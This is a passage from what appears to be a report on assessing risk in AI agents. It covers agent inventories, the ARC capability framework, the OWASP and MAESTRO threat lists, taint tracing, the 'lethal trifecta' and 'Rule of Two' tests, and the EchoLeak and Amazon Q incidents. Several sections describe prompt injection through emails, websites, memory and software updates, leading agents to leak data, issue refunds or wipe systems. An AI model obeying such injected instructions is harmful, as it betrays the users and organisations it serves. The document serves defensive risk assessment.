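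*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an Agent Bill of Materials. Its sample entry for a file-management server lists the version, the folders the server may read or write, the date of the last audit and a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the software changes. Customers cannot compute a hash for a closed model such as Claude or GPT because they don't have its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so the proposal relies on a certificate from the provider for these models. The bill of materials is still a concept, with no software to produce it and no standards body supporting it.

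A narrower proposal may be easier to adopt. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes an inventory that covers only skills, which are packaged add-ons for agents. The inventory lists each skill's version, declared permissions, dependencies and known vulnerabilities in CycloneDX, an established format that companies' existing vulnerability-tracking software can read.

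These formats organise information but don't verify it. *AgentRiskBOM* acknowledges that it depends on accurate declarations. If the Gmail tool's developer wrongly enters "read", the bill of materials will repeat the mistake.

Giving each agent its own identity helps with verification, because if an agent uses an employee's account, neither the identity system nor the logs can reliably separate its actions from the employee's. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that the organisation can verify cryptographically, tying it to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and recording whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. IMDA also wants a central system, in effect an agent registry, to issue and track these identities and their permissions. The registry lists all of an organisation's agents, while an inventory describes one of them in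 detail, so each registry entry should link to an inventory. A registry won't include an agent that somebody has quietly connected through their own account, so scans are still necessary.

Standards for agent identity are at an early stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how to limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to decide whether a user may see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. Galluzzo reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), announces a summary of those responses and still invites comments, but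 does not yet offer finished guidelines.

### Third-party agents

A company that buys an agent may be unable to see its instructions, model version, memory or sub-agents. IMDA warns that customers can struggle to learn what information such an agent draws on, what it infers from conversations, and how the vendor stores and uses the data. Technical inspection helps only a little. *OAuthHub* could monitor the network traffic of closed-source apps from the user's side, but not what happened to the data on the companies' servers.

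The deployer can still record the purpose, the users, the affected people, the accounts it has connected and the scopes it has granted. For the rest, the inventory should separate facts the deployer has checked from the vendor's statements, and date each statement. IMDA recommends asking vendors to disclose capabilities and data handling, and to provide features such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the vendor can't supply them, the deployer can build its own alternative or limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data.

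The pharmaceutical company MSD, the subject of one of IMDA's case studies, confines vendors' agents to the vendors' own platforms by default. An agent built into one business application cannot act across the company's other systems unless MSD allows it. The case study comes from MSD and includes no data on incidents, but the reasoning is sound because actions that cross platforms may have had little testing, even if each vendor has tested its agent on its own platform.

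Contracts can require a vendor to disclose more, but they have to be in place before the agent connects. Nannini and colleagues point out that this is impossible when an agent picks an unfamiliar tool at run time, and that the EU AI Act gives the agent's provider no way to compel the tool's operator to cooperate. The NIST project's initial work also leaves out external agents from untrusted sources.

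Narrow permissions make some of these unknowns less important. If a vendor's agent has a read-only token for one folder, it cannot use that token to alter the folder or open another, whatever its hidden instructions contain. But the token does not limit what the vendor does with the files once the agent has read them, so the deployer should settle the terms for retention, reuse and onward sharing before granting access.

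## Deriving risks from what the agent can do

An inventory lists what an agent can reach and do, but the assessor still has to work out what could go wrong. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which Khoo and colleagues published in December 2025, gives developers a list of risks to start from. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, maintains it online. IMDA's framework for agents refers readers to ARC for sample controls, according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*.

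A developer using ARC identifies the agent's capabilities and looks up the matching risks in a register. The developer then scores each risk, drops those that score too low, applies controls to the rest and judges what risk remains.

### Three sources of risk

ARC attributes every risk to a component (the model, tools, instructions or memory), the system's design or one of its capabilities. The design covers how the organisation connects agents, what roles and access it gives them, and how it monitors and traces their behaviour.

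The published register contains 46 risks, of which 11 come from components, 7 from design and 28 from capabilities. Nearly every agent has the components and some kind of design, so the 18 component and design risks form a common baseline. The other 28 depend on which of 13 capabilities the agent has.

| Heading | Capability | What the agent can do | A risk from the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning and goal management | Turn a broad instruction into steps and adjust them | The plan overlooks safety |
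| Cognitive | Agent delegation | Give subtasks to other agents | A task goes to an agent with the wrong role or access |
| Cognitive | Tool use | Choose the best tool for a subtask | The agent picks the wrong tool |
| Interaction | Natural language communication | Converse with people and write documents | The agent presents invented facts as true |
| Interaction | Multimodal understanding and generation | Interpret or produce images, audio and video | The agent produces offensive content |
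| Interaction | Official communication | Send outsiders messages on the organisation's behalf, without human oversight | The agent makes a promise the organisation cannot keep |
| Interaction | Business transactions | Make payments, reservations and other commitments | The agent exceeds its authorised limits |
| Interaction | Internet and search access | Search the web for information | A malicious website injects instructions |
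| Interaction | Computer use | Control a mouse and keyboard | The agent exposes data from a logged-in account |
| Interaction | Other programmatic interfaces | Exchange data with outside software | The agent misuses an unfamiliar interface |
| Operational | Code execution | Write, run and debug code | The code contains a security flaw |
| Operational | File and data management | Read, create and change files and databases | The agent deletes a database table |
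| Operational | System management | Change settings and computing resources | The agent misconfigures a server |

Some of these definitions are narrower than their names suggest. "Tool use" means choosing between tools, so an agent with a single search tool doesn't have it. "Official communication" covers only messages sent without human oversight, so a firm could remove this capability and its risks from the assessment by adding an approval step. But a hurried reviewer can still approve a false promise, so it would be safer to keep the risk on the list and record the approval step as a control.

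According to GovTech Singapore's *Introducing the ARC Framework*, an agent has a capability only when it has both the action and the tool or resource that enables it. An agent that can access a terminal but has no permission to run commands can't execute code. Developers should therefore work from the effective permissions in the inventory. The email summariser from the previous section is a borderline case because it would gain the official communication capability as soon as its tool could send email. The assessor should therefore flag the unused permission now.

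GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* advises that if one agent in a system has a capability, the whole system has it. The assessor can find the system's capabilities by following the chains of delegation in the inventory.

### The argument for capabilities

Khoo and colleagues give three reasons to organise the assessment around capabilities. One is that tools and actions don't match up one to one. Google SERP, Serper, SerpAPI and Perplexity's search interface all let an agent search the web, and a malicious web page is a problem whichever one the agent uses. A single connection, such as the GitHub server described earlier, can also give an agent several capabilities. Separate rules for every tool would soon be out of date and would probably contradict one another.

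The number of tools supports this argument. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP server repositories. One organisation uses a tiny fraction of these, but its developers can add more at any time. A governance team that already has controls for web search doesn't have to start again when the developers switch search providers.

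Another reason is that capabilities help an organisation decide which agents to examine more closely. Khoo and colleagues write that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier", particularly when the capabilities have a significant impact. Impact matters because an agent that can only make payments may do more damage than one that can plan, converse, search the web and interpret images. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes the same problem with counting tools. It gives read-only access to internal data a weight of 0.5 and irreversible write access a weight of 5. If an assessor added up the weights, 40 internal read-only tools would contribute 20 points and a tool for wire transfers only 5. The paper therefore limits how much the number of tools can add to the score, and a count of capabilities needs similar caution.

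The last reason is that people without technical training can understand risks that come from actions. A compliance officer can discuss what happens if an agent makes a wrong payment without knowing which software sends the money. This is plausible, although the paper doesn't test it.

### What the grouping loses

The main drawback of grouping tools is that one category can contain very different actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades 24 workplace tools by how much harm an attacker could do with each. Listing files is at level 0, deleting a file is at level 3, and sharing a file is at level 5, the highest level any of the tools reaches. ARC puts all three actions in the same category, file and data management.

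Even a single tool can be too broad a unit for identifying risks, as the tiers in *Do I Need the Cloud?* showed. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* places sending an email at level 3 or 4, depending on whether the recipient is outside the organisation.

The register can therefore list risks that an agent doesn't have. GovTech applied an earlier version of ARC to a fact-checking system that its own staff had built. The system could read an internal database but not change it. Because it had the file and data capability, its listed risks still included "overwriting or deleting database tables or files". The assessors scored this risk 1 out of 5 for both impact and likelihood and dropped it, so the grouping took up only a little of their time.

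The opposite mistake is more serious. If a team scores file and data management by what the agent usually does, such as listing files, it may miss the one tool that can share them with outsiders. The team can avoid this by using the capability to find the risks, then scoring each risk against the most harmful action that the inventory lists under that capability. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sensibly classifies each tool by its broadest effect and allows a lower class only for narrowly defined uses, so anything unrecognised keeps the higher class. The paper warns against shortcuts such as assuming that a database command beginning with SELECT only reads data, because the command may call a function that does more.

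An organisation can also divide the capabilities themselves. GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* suggests that a hospital separate communication with patients from support for clinical decisions, because different regulations apply, and that a financial firm separate stock, bond and currency trading. It also advises keeping the original 13 capabilities, since another team may need them later. This is a reasonable compromise if the organisation adds a subdivision only when it would change a score, a control or a legal duty.

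### Writing an entry in the risk register

Each risk in an ARC register must meet three conditions. It must originate in a component, the design or a capability. It must involve one of three failure modes: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. And it must lead to at least one of nine listed hazards.

Four of the hazards concern security: harm to data, to applications, to infrastructure and networks, and to identity and access management. The other five concern safety: illegal activities (including help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons), discriminatory or hateful content, inappropriate content, harm to users, and misrepresentation. No category clearly covers an agent that simply loses the organisation's money, but Khoo and colleagues intend the list as an aid to thinking, not as a strict taxonomy.

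The paper gives three examples.

| Risk | Source | Failure mode | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwhelms a database with inefficient or repeated queries | File and data management (capability) | Agent failure | Security: application and infrastructure |
| A malicious website injects instructions | Internet and search access (capability) | External manipulation | All the security and safety hazards |
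| A poorly built tool fails to check a user's identity or permissions before a privileged action | Tools (component) | Tool or resource malfunction | Security: identity and access management |

The conditions make brainstorming more systematic. ARC has 20 possible sources of risk (four components, three aspects of design and 13 capabilities) and three failure modes, so a team has 60 pairs to consider. Some pairs make no sense, such as Khoo and colleagues' example of a tool or resource malfunction in the instructions component, since instructions are text and have no parts that could malfunction. They recommend discretion and suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support.

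The unlawful emails in Voroshilov's simulation satisfy all three conditions: the source is official communication, the failure mode is agent failure, and the hazard is illegal activity. The asset manager would not have found an entry for this risk in the published register. Its two entries under official communication cover inaccurate promises and misleading people about whether a human wrote the message. The register also includes vague instructions and excessive permissions, which both contributed to the breaches, but neither entry mentions consent.

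Someone at the firm would have had to ask how official communication could fail there. GovTech Singapore's guidance for governance teams calls for this kind of work. One of its examples adapts the general risk of exposing personal information from a database to a Singapore healthcare provider, specifying patient records, the laws that protect them and the three-day deadline for notifying the regulator. A team that only copies the general wording into a checklist hasn't yet assessed its own agent.

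### Three levels of control

The register attaches controls to each risk, and each control has a level that determines how much freedom the developer has.

| Level | What the developer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Cardinal | Adopt it as written | Log everything that goes into and comes out of the model |
| 1: Standard | Adopt it or adapt it meaningfully | Require human approval before high-impact actions |
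| 2: Best practice | Consider it, especially for high-risk systems | Read the model's system card before choosing the model |

The levels replaced a simpler system of two lists of baseline controls, which GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* describes. An organisation could enforce the shorter list everywhere and reserve the longer one for critical systems. Levels are more flexible because an organisation can decide about each control separately.

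To adapt a Level 1 control, an organisation must turn a general instruction into a rule that fits its own systems. In one of GovTech's examples, a company requires a manager's approval for transactions above $1,000 or changes to more than 100 records, while smaller actions go ahead with a notification. An auditor can test that rule, whereas the term "high-impact" alone leaves too much to the developer's judgement.

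The register doesn't always assign levels consistently. It places human approval before high-impact actions at Level 1, but a Level 0 control also requires human confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions". A developer may therefore find nearly the same safeguard adaptable under one risk and compulsory under another. A governance team should resolve such conflicts before it issues the register.

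The controls for a single risk can also be incomplete. Against malicious websites, Khoo and colleagues recommend using filters to detect injected instructions, neutralising special characters in web content, and using structured search services instead of copying whole pages. These controls make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't limit what the agent can do if one does. The register includes controls that do this elsewhere, such as granting agents only the permissions they need, but a team that reads only the entry for malicious websites would miss them.

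### The two worked cases

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical agents. Researcher searches the web and compiles a report on a question. Vibe Coder builds simple web apps from descriptions given by people without technical skills. It writes and runs the app, then deploys it to a staging environment, where users can test it before release.

| | Researcher | Vibe Coder |
|---|---|---|
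| Capabilities | Planning, natural language communication, internet and search access | The same three, plus tool use, code execution, file and data management, and system management |
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Relevance threshold | Impact 3, likelihood 4 | Impact 3, likelihood 3 |
| Relevant risks after scoring | 10 | 25 |
| Controls for those risks | 17 | No figure given |

The impact and likelihood scales both run from 1 to 5, and a risk counts as relevant only if it reaches the minimum on each. For Researcher, prompt injection from a malicious website scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done it in practice and need no access to the system. For Vibe Coder, deleting a database scores 3 for impact, since the app is only in staging, and 4 for likelihood, because a coding tool from the company Replit had already deleted one.

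#### Capabilities or threshold?

Researcher has 38 applicable risks and Vibe Coder has 48. The difference comes entirely from capabilities, because the threshold applies only after scoring. Khoo and colleagues say that Vibe Coder has twice as many capability risks as Researcher. If that is exact, Researcher has 10 capability risks and Vibe Coder has 20, and the two agents share the same 28 risks from components and design.

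Vibe Coder has 25 relevant risks and Researcher has 10, but Vibe Coder's extra capabilities explain only part of the difference. Vibe Coder has all of Researcher's capabilities, and its extra ones add only 10 applicable risks. Even if all 10 are relevant, at least five of the 15 additional relevant risks must apply to both agents but count as relevant only for Vibe Coder, either because they score higher there or because the threshold is lower.

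Khoo and colleagues partly attribute the difference to Vibe Coder's lower threshold, which they say reflects a more cautious company. They don't publish Vibe Coder's scores, so readers can't calculate how much the threshold contributed. They do publish Researcher's scores, and applying Vibe Coder's threshold to them leaves the same nine risks relevant. (The appendix marks nine as relevant, although the main text says 10.) One of GovTech's more cautious example thresholds, impact 3 and likelihood 2, would add only two more. The choice of threshold could have made much more difference for Vibe Coder than it did for Researcher.

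Capabilities can also raise the scores of risks that both agents share. Researcher scores only 1 for the impact of weak tool authentication because it performs no privileged actions. An agent that changes system settings would presumably score higher on the same risk. Because capabilities can both add risks and raise scores, their effect is harder to separate from that of the threshold.

#### Figures that do not match the register

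The published risk counts don't match the published register. Vibe Coder is reported to have 48 applicable risks, but the register contains only 46. Applying the printed register to each agent's capabilities gives 28 risks for Researcher and 37 for Vibe Coder. The appendix also has 28 scored rows for Researcher, but it includes one risk twice and omits another, runaway feedback between agents. The main text lists risks 53 and 54 as relevant to Researcher, though neither number exists in the register. It also lists a risk from computer use, which Researcher cannot do.

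The main text probably describes an earlier, longer register. The gap between the agents is similar in both versions, so the examples still show how the method works, but nobody should quote 38 or 48 as results from the current one. Khoo and colleagues repeated the same figures in the July 2026 conference version, which leaves out the appendices and refers readers to the website.

GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* also has 46 risks, with 88 controls. A copy on the website of LatticeFlow, a vendor, titled *GovTech / Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, dates this version to December 2025. The copy lists 108 controls because it counts a control once for each risk it addresses. An older page, GovTech Singapore's *Baseline Risks*, lists 21 risks from components and design, while the current register has 18. An organisation should therefore record which version it used, or a later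 reviewer may be unable to reproduce its numbers. ARCvisor, Foo and colleagues' software for automating the method, makes this easier by keeping the register in files with a record of every change.

### Where the method falls short

ARC derives risks from one capability at a time, but some risks appear only when an agent has two. An agent that can read internal files and access the internet could pass a confidential document to an outsider, which neither capability would allow alone. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge these "combinatorial risks" but leave them to the assessment of residual risk, after the team has chosen its controls. GovTech provides no standard template for that assessment because it depends so much on the particular agent.

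A team needs to check pairs of capabilities while the design can still change, because the easiest solution may be to remove one of the two. This would not take long. Researcher's three capabilities form three pairs and Vibe Coder's seven form 21, few enough for a team to discuss each pair.

Assessors can still catch risks in the final assessment that they missed in the scoring. For the fact-checking system, GovTech's assessors scored the risk of errors spreading from one agent to the next at 3 for impact and 2 for likelihood, which was below the threshold. They later named much the same problem, false information spreading through the verification steps, as one of three main residual risks. Teams should therefore keep a record of the risks they drop, with the scores and reasons.

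The suggestion to admit only documented risks has a similar drawback. It keeps the register short and gives reviewers a source to check, but somebody usually has to suffer an incident or publish a study before a risk can be added. A firm that worried in 2025 about its agent emailing people without consent might have found no study of that failure. GovTech partly makes up for this by asking developers to imagine the worst that could happen if a capability malfunctioned or someone misused it. A register could also have a provisional section for plausible risks without published evidence, each with a review date.

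The largest gap is the lack of empirical validation of the risks and controls, which Khoo and colleagues leave to future work in both the original and conference versions. They haven't shown that teams using ARC find more risks than teams using threat modelling or their own judgement, or that the recommended controls reduce incidents. IMDA's reference to ARC shows that another government body considers it useful, but this is much weaker evidence. For now, the case for ARC rests on its logic and worked examples, which are enough to justify using it as a starting list but not to treat an agent as safe because it has passed.

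### Dimensional governance

A capability list can also miss a change in how people use an agent. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) instead proposes tracking decision authority, process autonomy and accountability, the three dimensions mentioned earlier. One of its thresholds for changing oversight is reached when people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples.

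Engin and Hand's best example is a clinical system that only gives advice. As clinicians come to trust it, they rarely overrule it, so in practice the system makes the decisions. Its tools and permissions haven't changed, so an ARC assessment would list the same capabilities. Engin and Hand suggest that a hospital detect this shift by tracking how often clinicians overrule the system.

These dimensions are hard to measure. Engin and Hand argue that economists also had to construct measures such as GDP, but they accept that validated measures are future work. Their proposal, like ARC, has no empirical evaluation. It is also less useful to a developer who needs a list of risks quickly, because the developer could know that an agent has a lot of authority without knowing that it might delete a database.

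Engin and Hand intend their dimensions to complement categories, so an organisation can use both. It can derive its risks from the agent's capabilities and track a few simple measures, such as the share of recommendations that staff reject. If that share falls sharply, the agent may have improved or reviewers may have stopped checking its recommendations. The organisation should find out which before it relies on human review as a control.

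## Deriving risks from attackers and the flow of untrusted data

A developer using a capability list can see that an agent reads email and issues refunds, but may not notice that a stranger's email could cause the agent to issue a refund. Threat modelling looks for such connections by examining the system from an attacker's point of view. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, sums up the method in four questions, which ask what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough.

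IMDA recommends threat modelling as a supplement to risk assessment because it produces specific sequences of events, which make it easier to choose the right controls.

### Assets, entry points and trust boundaries

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their records, saves notes for later sessions, sends replies and issues refunds. The team starts with the assets, which are the things an attacker might want to steal, alter or disable. Here they include the customer records, the shop's money and its email account.

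Entry points are the places where an outsider's data enters the system. They include the inbox, updates to the agent's tools, and the customer records, where customers write their own delivery instructions that the agent reads during a lookup. A trust boundary is any point where data or requests pass between parties that should not fully trust each other, such as where an email enters the model's input or the model's request reaches the payment system.

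The team then asks how someone could abuse each of these. An established method called STRIDE lists six kinds of threat to consider: pretending to be someone else, altering data, denying having taken an action, disclosing information, disrupting a service and gaining extra privileges. At the boundary with the payment system, for example, the team would ask whether a customer could get a refund without the manager's approval it requires. OWASP warns that STRIDE was developed from traditional software weaknesses, so teams have to extend it for AI.

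The answers depend on who the attacker is. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes seven kinds of attacker by what each can access. Three matter most for the shop: an outsider who controls text the agent will read, a supplier or intruder who can tamper with its software, and an employee who can change its settings. A filter on incoming email may stop the outsider, but it does not stop the other two.

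### What the published lists count

OWASP's guide lists 17 threats and sorts them under six yes-or-no questions about the agent.

| Question about the agent | Threats to consider if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does it decide its own steps? | Goal manipulation; misaligned and deceptive behaviours; untraceable actions |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning; cascading hallucinations |
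| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing and impersonation |
| Does it need people to work effectively? | Overwhelming the human reviewers; manipulating users |
| Does it depend on several interacting agents? | Poisoned communication; rogue agents; human attacks on multi-agent systems |

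A team can answer all six questions from its inventory, which makes this the easiest of the lists to apply to a configuration. But the questions don't shorten the list much. The support agent works alone, so the last three threats don't apply to it, but the other 14 do. At least 11 will apply to any agent that plans, remembers and uses tools. The team still has to turn each heading into a specific event, as it does with the general entries in the ARC register.

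OWASP (2025) also publishes a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications, to which hundreds of experts contributed. The matches in the last column below are approximate.

| Top 10 entry | What it covers | Closest threat in the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objective | Goal manipulation |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Tool misuse |
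| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts under a false identity or with excessive access | Privilege compromise; identity spoofing |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component is malicious or compromised | Supply chain compromise |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code | Unexpected code execution |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information enters what the agent stores or retrieves | Memory poisoning |
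| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Poisoned communication; protocol abuse |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected steps or agents | Cascading hallucinations |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People act on harmful output because they trust the agent | Manipulating users |
| Rogue agents | An agent operates outside its intended role | Rogue agents |

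TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* stresses that the entries come from real incidents, which is a good reason to take them seriously but doesn't establish how often each one happens. The short list also has no separate entry for untraceable actions. A team preparing for an audit should add one, because with poor logs it couldn't prove that its other controls worked.

MAESTRO, which the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, classifies threats by the layer of the architecture where they occur. Its seven layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The consultancy site Tech Jacks Solutions counts 39 threats across these layers. Corrupting the support agent's notes would be a threat to data operations, while altering the logs of that corruption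 would be a threat to evaluation and observability. Going through the layers helps a team notice parts of the system that it might otherwise overlook. OWASP suggests that organisations consider using MAESTRO, but chose not to follow it in its own work, partly because formal methods can deter newcomers and partly because MAESTRO also covers traditional software and machine-learning threats.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) has the fewest categories. Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four groups of components: the application that gathers and interprets input, the reasoning core, the orchestration of memory, tools and retrieved content, and the rendering of responses. It maps two main risks across these groups, disclosure of sensitive data and "rogue actions", which may be accidental or malicious. It also maps three controls: user approval, limited permissions, and logs that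 people can inspect. Two risks are too few for a register, but the map is still useful because it treats displaying an answer as a security boundary. An application can leak data by loading a link or image that the agent has put in its answer, and a list of tools would not include that route.

All four schemes cover attacks through memory and tools, but they count them differently. One malicious email to the support agent could count as goal manipulation, tool misuse and impersonation in OWASP's longer list, as a threat at two or three MAESTRO layers, and as both of Google's risks. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang don't treat attack names as mutually exclusive, because real attacks often combine several. A register should therefore record the event once and attach the scheme's names as labels. Otherwise a team could appear to have more risk only because it used a more detailed list. For most teams,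 OWASP's six questions are the best starting point.

### Following untrusted data

According to NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, an attack through data needs a way for the attacker's data to enter the system and a harmful effect that the data can trigger. Taint tracing is a way to find routes from one to the other. Data is tainted if an outsider may control it, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. IMDA recommends taint tracing for complex agents and refers organisations for instructions to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's draft addendum on securing agentic AI.

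A team can do this on paper in five steps:

1. List everything the agent reads, and mark each source that an outsider can write to or influence.
2. Draw an arrow for every route the data can take, including into memory and back out again.
3. Mark everything downstream of an untrusted source as untrusted too. If a model reads one untrusted email, its later outputs and tool calls all count as untrusted.
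4. Mark the consequential actions. NVIDIA includes anything that needs a user's delegated authority, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and anything that causes a physical change.
5. Flag every path from an untrusted source to a consequential action, and decide what to do about it.

The support agent's graph has eight arrows.

| Arrow | Does it carry untrusted data? | Result |
|---|---|---|
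| Customer's email → model | Yes, anyone can write to the inbox | Untrusted source |
| Customer record → model | Yes, customers write the delivery instructions | Untrusted source |
| Refund policy → model | No, only authorised staff can edit it | No action needed |
| Model → saved notes | Yes | The notes become untrusted |
| Saved notes → model | Yes, in every later session | Delayed route |
| Model → ticket label | Yes | Minor, because staff can correct a label |
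| Model → email to any address | Yes | **Flag:** could disclose customer records |
| Model → refund | Yes | **Flag:** could pay the wrong person |

Two untrusted sources and two consequential actions give four direct paths. Each also has a delayed version that passes through the saved notes, making eight in total. The delayed paths are the hardest to notice. If the support agent saved a false refund policy on Monday and applied it to an innocent customer on Friday, a reviewer who read only Friday's email would find nothing suspicious. OWASP describes a similar case in which an attacker plants a false refund policy in memory that several customer-service agents share.

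The team can block or narrow most of these paths without having to recognise malicious text. Software outside the model could limit each lookup to the customer who opened the ticket and send replies only to the address on that customer's account. A malicious email might still lead to a bad reply, but it could no longer make the agent send one customer's details to someone else. The payment system could check each refund against the original order, and the agent could save notes only by choosing from a fixed list. A register entry for the remaining risk should give the source, the path, the action and the control, so a reviewer can see which part of the path the control is meant to block.

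#### When the paths cannot be listed

The support agent has only one model and a few tools. Larger agents have far more routes. NVIDIA divides systems into four levels by how predictable those routes are.

| Level | How the system chooses its steps | What NVIDIA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Inference API | One request leads to one call to one model | Standard interface security |
| 1: Deterministic | A programmer fixes the order of several calls | Trace the data by hand and keep it away from sensitive tools |
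| 2: Weakly autonomous | The model chooses between branches at fixed points, with no loops | List the paths, then isolate or clean untrusted data |
| 3: Fully autonomous | The model freely calls tools and revises its plan | Clean untrusted data, trace taint during use and consider manual approval |

These levels describe how the system chooses its next step, not whether it needs human approval to act. An agent that asks permission before every payment can still be at level 3. NVIDIA also says a higher level does not in itself mean more risk. It concluded from its early experience of securing such systems that most of the risk lies in the tools. A level 1 system that passes strangers' text to a payment tool may therefore be less safe than a level 3 agent with no sensitive tools.

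NVIDIA recommends taint tracing at level 3, even though it calls it "almost intractable" in the general case because a loop can carry untrusted data to any other part of the system. The two statements are compatible if the tracing happens while the agent runs. The software then only has to detect that a session has received untrusted data, without predicting the data's path, and block the sensitive tools or ask for authorisation again. This works well for an agent that occasionally opens an outside web page, but badly for the support agent, which reads a stranger's email in every session and would need authorisation for every refund.

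In theory, the loop makes the analysis simpler but cruder. If any data can reach any tool, the assessor doesn't have to list paths and can just ask whether the agent has both an untrusted source and a consequential action.

### Tests for dangerous combinations

Two well-known tests take this approach. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, described the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent fails the test if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent collect the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

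Reviewers who approve tools one at a time can miss this combination. OWASP warns that agents can chain tools to get around controls even when each tool enforces its own restrictions. A single connection can also supply all three elements. In one of Willison's examples, an agent using the GitHub server could read a stranger's comment on a public project, open a private project and publish what it found there.

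Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, covers more kinds of harm. Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised through human approval or another reliable check.

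The difference between the tests becomes clear when they are applied to three configurations.

| Configuration | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent that can email any address | Fails | Fails | Disclosure of customer records |
| Support agent that can issue refunds but cannot send messages | Passes | Fails | Fraudulent refunds |
| Asset manager's agent from Voroshilov's simulation | Passes | Passes | Unlawful marketing emails |

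Willison's test concerns data theft, so it misses the fraudulent refunds. Meta's test catches them because issuing a refund changes state. If the firm's contact records contain no text written by outsiders, both tests miss the unlawful marketing, which needed no attacker.

Another weakness of Meta's test is that it covers only one session. If the support agent reads a malicious email in one session and saves a note, a later session that uses the note may appear to contain no untrusted input. The assessor should count shared or long-term memory as untrusted whenever outsiders can influence what goes into it. An agent with only two of the properties can also cause harm. For example, an agent that has no private data but reads strangers' comments and can post from the company's public account could publish something defamatory. Passing either test therefore rules out one kind of attack, or makes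 it much harder, but the assessor learns little from it about the size of the remaining risks.

### Two incidents

Microsoft 365 Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta when researchers found a flaw in it, called EchoLeak, in 2025. Copilot could read incoming email and search a company's internal files, and its answers could trigger requests to an outside server. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, says the flaw proved that "zero-click" data theft, which requires no click from the victim, was possible. Although this was a demonstration and not a known theft, it is good evidence that the configuration mattered, because an attacker who sent the same email to an assistant without access to internal files would have had nothing confidential to collect.

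In the second case, OWASP reports that a real attacker inserted a destructive instruction into the public code repository of Amazon Q, a coding assistant, and that Amazon unknowingly included it in version 1.84.0. The instruction was for the assistant to wipe the system almost back to its factory state, but it failed to run as intended. According to Cycode, the assistant had more than 950,000 installations, though that figure does not show how many people received the faulty version.

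The damage could have been serious because a coding assistant can run commands on a developer's computer. But a fault in the attack prevented that damage, so the incident can't show how much the configuration would have allowed.

Neither combination test would have been much help with Amazon Q. The attacker's aim was destruction, so the lethal trifecta did not apply. The instruction also arrived in an official update, which few teams would have counted as untrustworthy input under Meta's rule. A team tracing taint would have found this route only if it had included software updates among its sources. OWASP classifies the incident as a supply chain compromise in its longer guide but links it to tool misuse in its announcement of the Top 10. Both labels are reasonable, and a firm needs the controls suggested by each to be safe from similar updates. The supply chain label suggests checking updates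 before installation, and the tool misuse label suggests limiting which commands the assistant can run.

### Effort, oversight and harms without an attacker

Khoo and colleagues' objection that threat modelling is too complex for developers without security training applies to the full methods, since few developers could work through every MAESTRO layer unaided. But a developer can answer OWASP's six questions and apply Meta's test in an afternoon, using an inventory that the assessment needs anyway. It would be sensible to run these short tests on every agent and ask security specialists to model any that fail or could cause severe harm.

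The short tests depend on correct answers, and a developer can easily get one wrong. Someone at the shop might mark the customer database as trusted because the shop owns it, forgetting that customers write the delivery instructions. A security specialist should therefore check the list of untrusted sources even when a developer does the rest. No study in this literature compares the results of trained and untrained teams, so the saving in effort is easier to defend than the quality of the results.

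Khoo and colleagues also object that the recommended controls rely heavily on human oversight. This is partly fair, because although NVIDIA describes manual approval as a last resort for level 3 systems, many organisations will soon need it, since cleaning untrusted text is unreliable. OWASP lists overwhelming human reviewers as a separate threat, because an attacker can send so many requests that people approve them without reading. Where possible, a team should first remove a permission or restrict a recipient, and keep human approval for the few actions that still need it.

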